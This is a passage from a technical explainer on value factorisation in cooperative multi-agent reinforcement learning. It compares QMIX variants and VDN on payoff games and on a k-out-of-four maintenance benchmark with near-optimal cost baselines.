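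Tao and colleagues address this by fitting in several rounds. Each round subtracts the payoff of the joint action found so far and replaces negative results with zero, so only improvements count. With this change, even a plain sum can lead the agents to the best joint action. In the three-action game, if the first round ends at a safe pair, the remaining table has 8 for the best pair and 0 everywhere else. With uniform data, the closest sum is 4.4 for the best pair, 1.8 if only one agent plays A and −0.9 otherwise, so the agents choose A. In the corridor game, though, if the first round ends with both robots on the detour, the remaining improvements are 2 for the two best pairs and 0 for the others. This is the XOR game again, and the closest sum is 1 for every pair. Tao and colleagues report better results than existing methods on predator-prey tasks with strong interactions and on StarCraft.

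*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) instead removes the constraint by allowing negative weights in QMIX's architecture. It relies on near-greedy exploration to make the individual choices agree with the joint one. In a three-action game with payoffs 12, −12 and 0, the method recovered the whole payoff table, while QMIX's agents chose safe actions. In a second game, where the best pair earns 12 and an easier one earns 10, it found the best pair and QMIX found the easier one. On three StarCraft maps and three football tasks, with five runs each, it beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN. The method also used a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states and a different learning target, so these results don't isolate the effect of removing the constraint.

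Their theoretical explanation doesn't hold as stated. They claim that, with near-greedy data, a fit that matches every payoff but misleads the individual agents is a saddle point, from which learning escapes. But their loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, which can't be negative, so a fit with zero loss is a minimum, not a saddle point. Something else must explain why their agents ended up with consistent choices.

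### Where a plain sum still works

Bhustali and colleagues measured how much performance is lost by using a sum, compared with near-optimal solutions, which most benchmarks lack. Their agents maintain a system of four components that wear out. At each step, an agent can leave its component alone, inspect it or repair it, without seeing the true damage. The system works as long as at least k of the four components work, so it needs all four at k = 4 (a series system) and only one at k = 1 (a parallel system).

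The systems had only four components, so a planning algorithm could compute near-optimal policies for one controller that knows everything. The researchers trained each learning method ten times per system, with a discount factor of 0.8, and estimated costs from 100,000 simulated runs. The table shows how much more the best of the ten policies cost than the near-optimal policy. The central learner picks the joint action directly, and the fixed rule is the best schedule found in a search over simple inspection-and-repair schedules.

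| Working components needed | Near-optimal cost | VDN | QMIX | Central learner | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 50.4 | +15.4% | +12.5% | +0.8% | +39% |
| 2 of 4 | 138.6 | +7.5% | +4.1% | +2.2% | +15% |
| 3 of 4 | 303.9 | +1.8% | +1.7% | +2.9% | +18% |
| 4 of 4 | 747.5 | −0.1% | 0.0% | +0.4% | +22% |

VDN matched the near-optimal policy in the series system, where its slightly negative loss is within sampling error, and beat the central learner when three components had to work. In the parallel system it was the worst of the learning methods, though still much better than the fixed rule. Methods that don't use sums also did worse with spare components. The average loss across all the decentralised methods rose from 0.3% in the series system to 10.3% in the parallel one. The best decentralised method in the parallel system, which used separate policies and a central value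 estimate, was 6.3% above the near-optimal cost.

Bhustali and colleagues suggest that additive values match the structure of series systems, but their two-agent example points to a different reason. In the example, two components have failed, repairs cost 50 and 30, and a system failure costs 240. These numbers follow the cost rule of the larger systems. The entries are the team's payoffs.

| Repairs | Series system | Parallel system |
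|---|---|---|
| neither | −240 | −240 |
| only component 1 | −290 | −50 |
| only component 2 | −270 | −30 |
| both | −80 | −80 |

The mixed difference is +240 for the series system and −240 for the parallel one, so the two are equally far from a sum. With uniform data, their fitted terms are the same up to a constant. In both systems, these terms favor repairing over not repairing by 120 − 50 = 70 for agent 1 and by 120 − 30 = 90 for agent 2, so both agents repair. This is the best choice in the series system, but it wastes 50 in the parallel system, where repairing component 2 alone would be enough. The sum leads to the best choice in the series system because its errors there don't change which joint action has the highest value.

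As in the three-action game, the data can change this. If agent 2 already repairs 95% of the time, a repair by agent 1 prevents a failure in only 5% of cases. It saves 12 on average and costs 50, so the fit correctly favors doing nothing for agent 1. But if agent 1 is already repairing 95% of the time, a repair by agent 2 saves 12 and costs 30, so agent 2 also does nothing, and the team keeps paying 50 for a repair it could get for 30.
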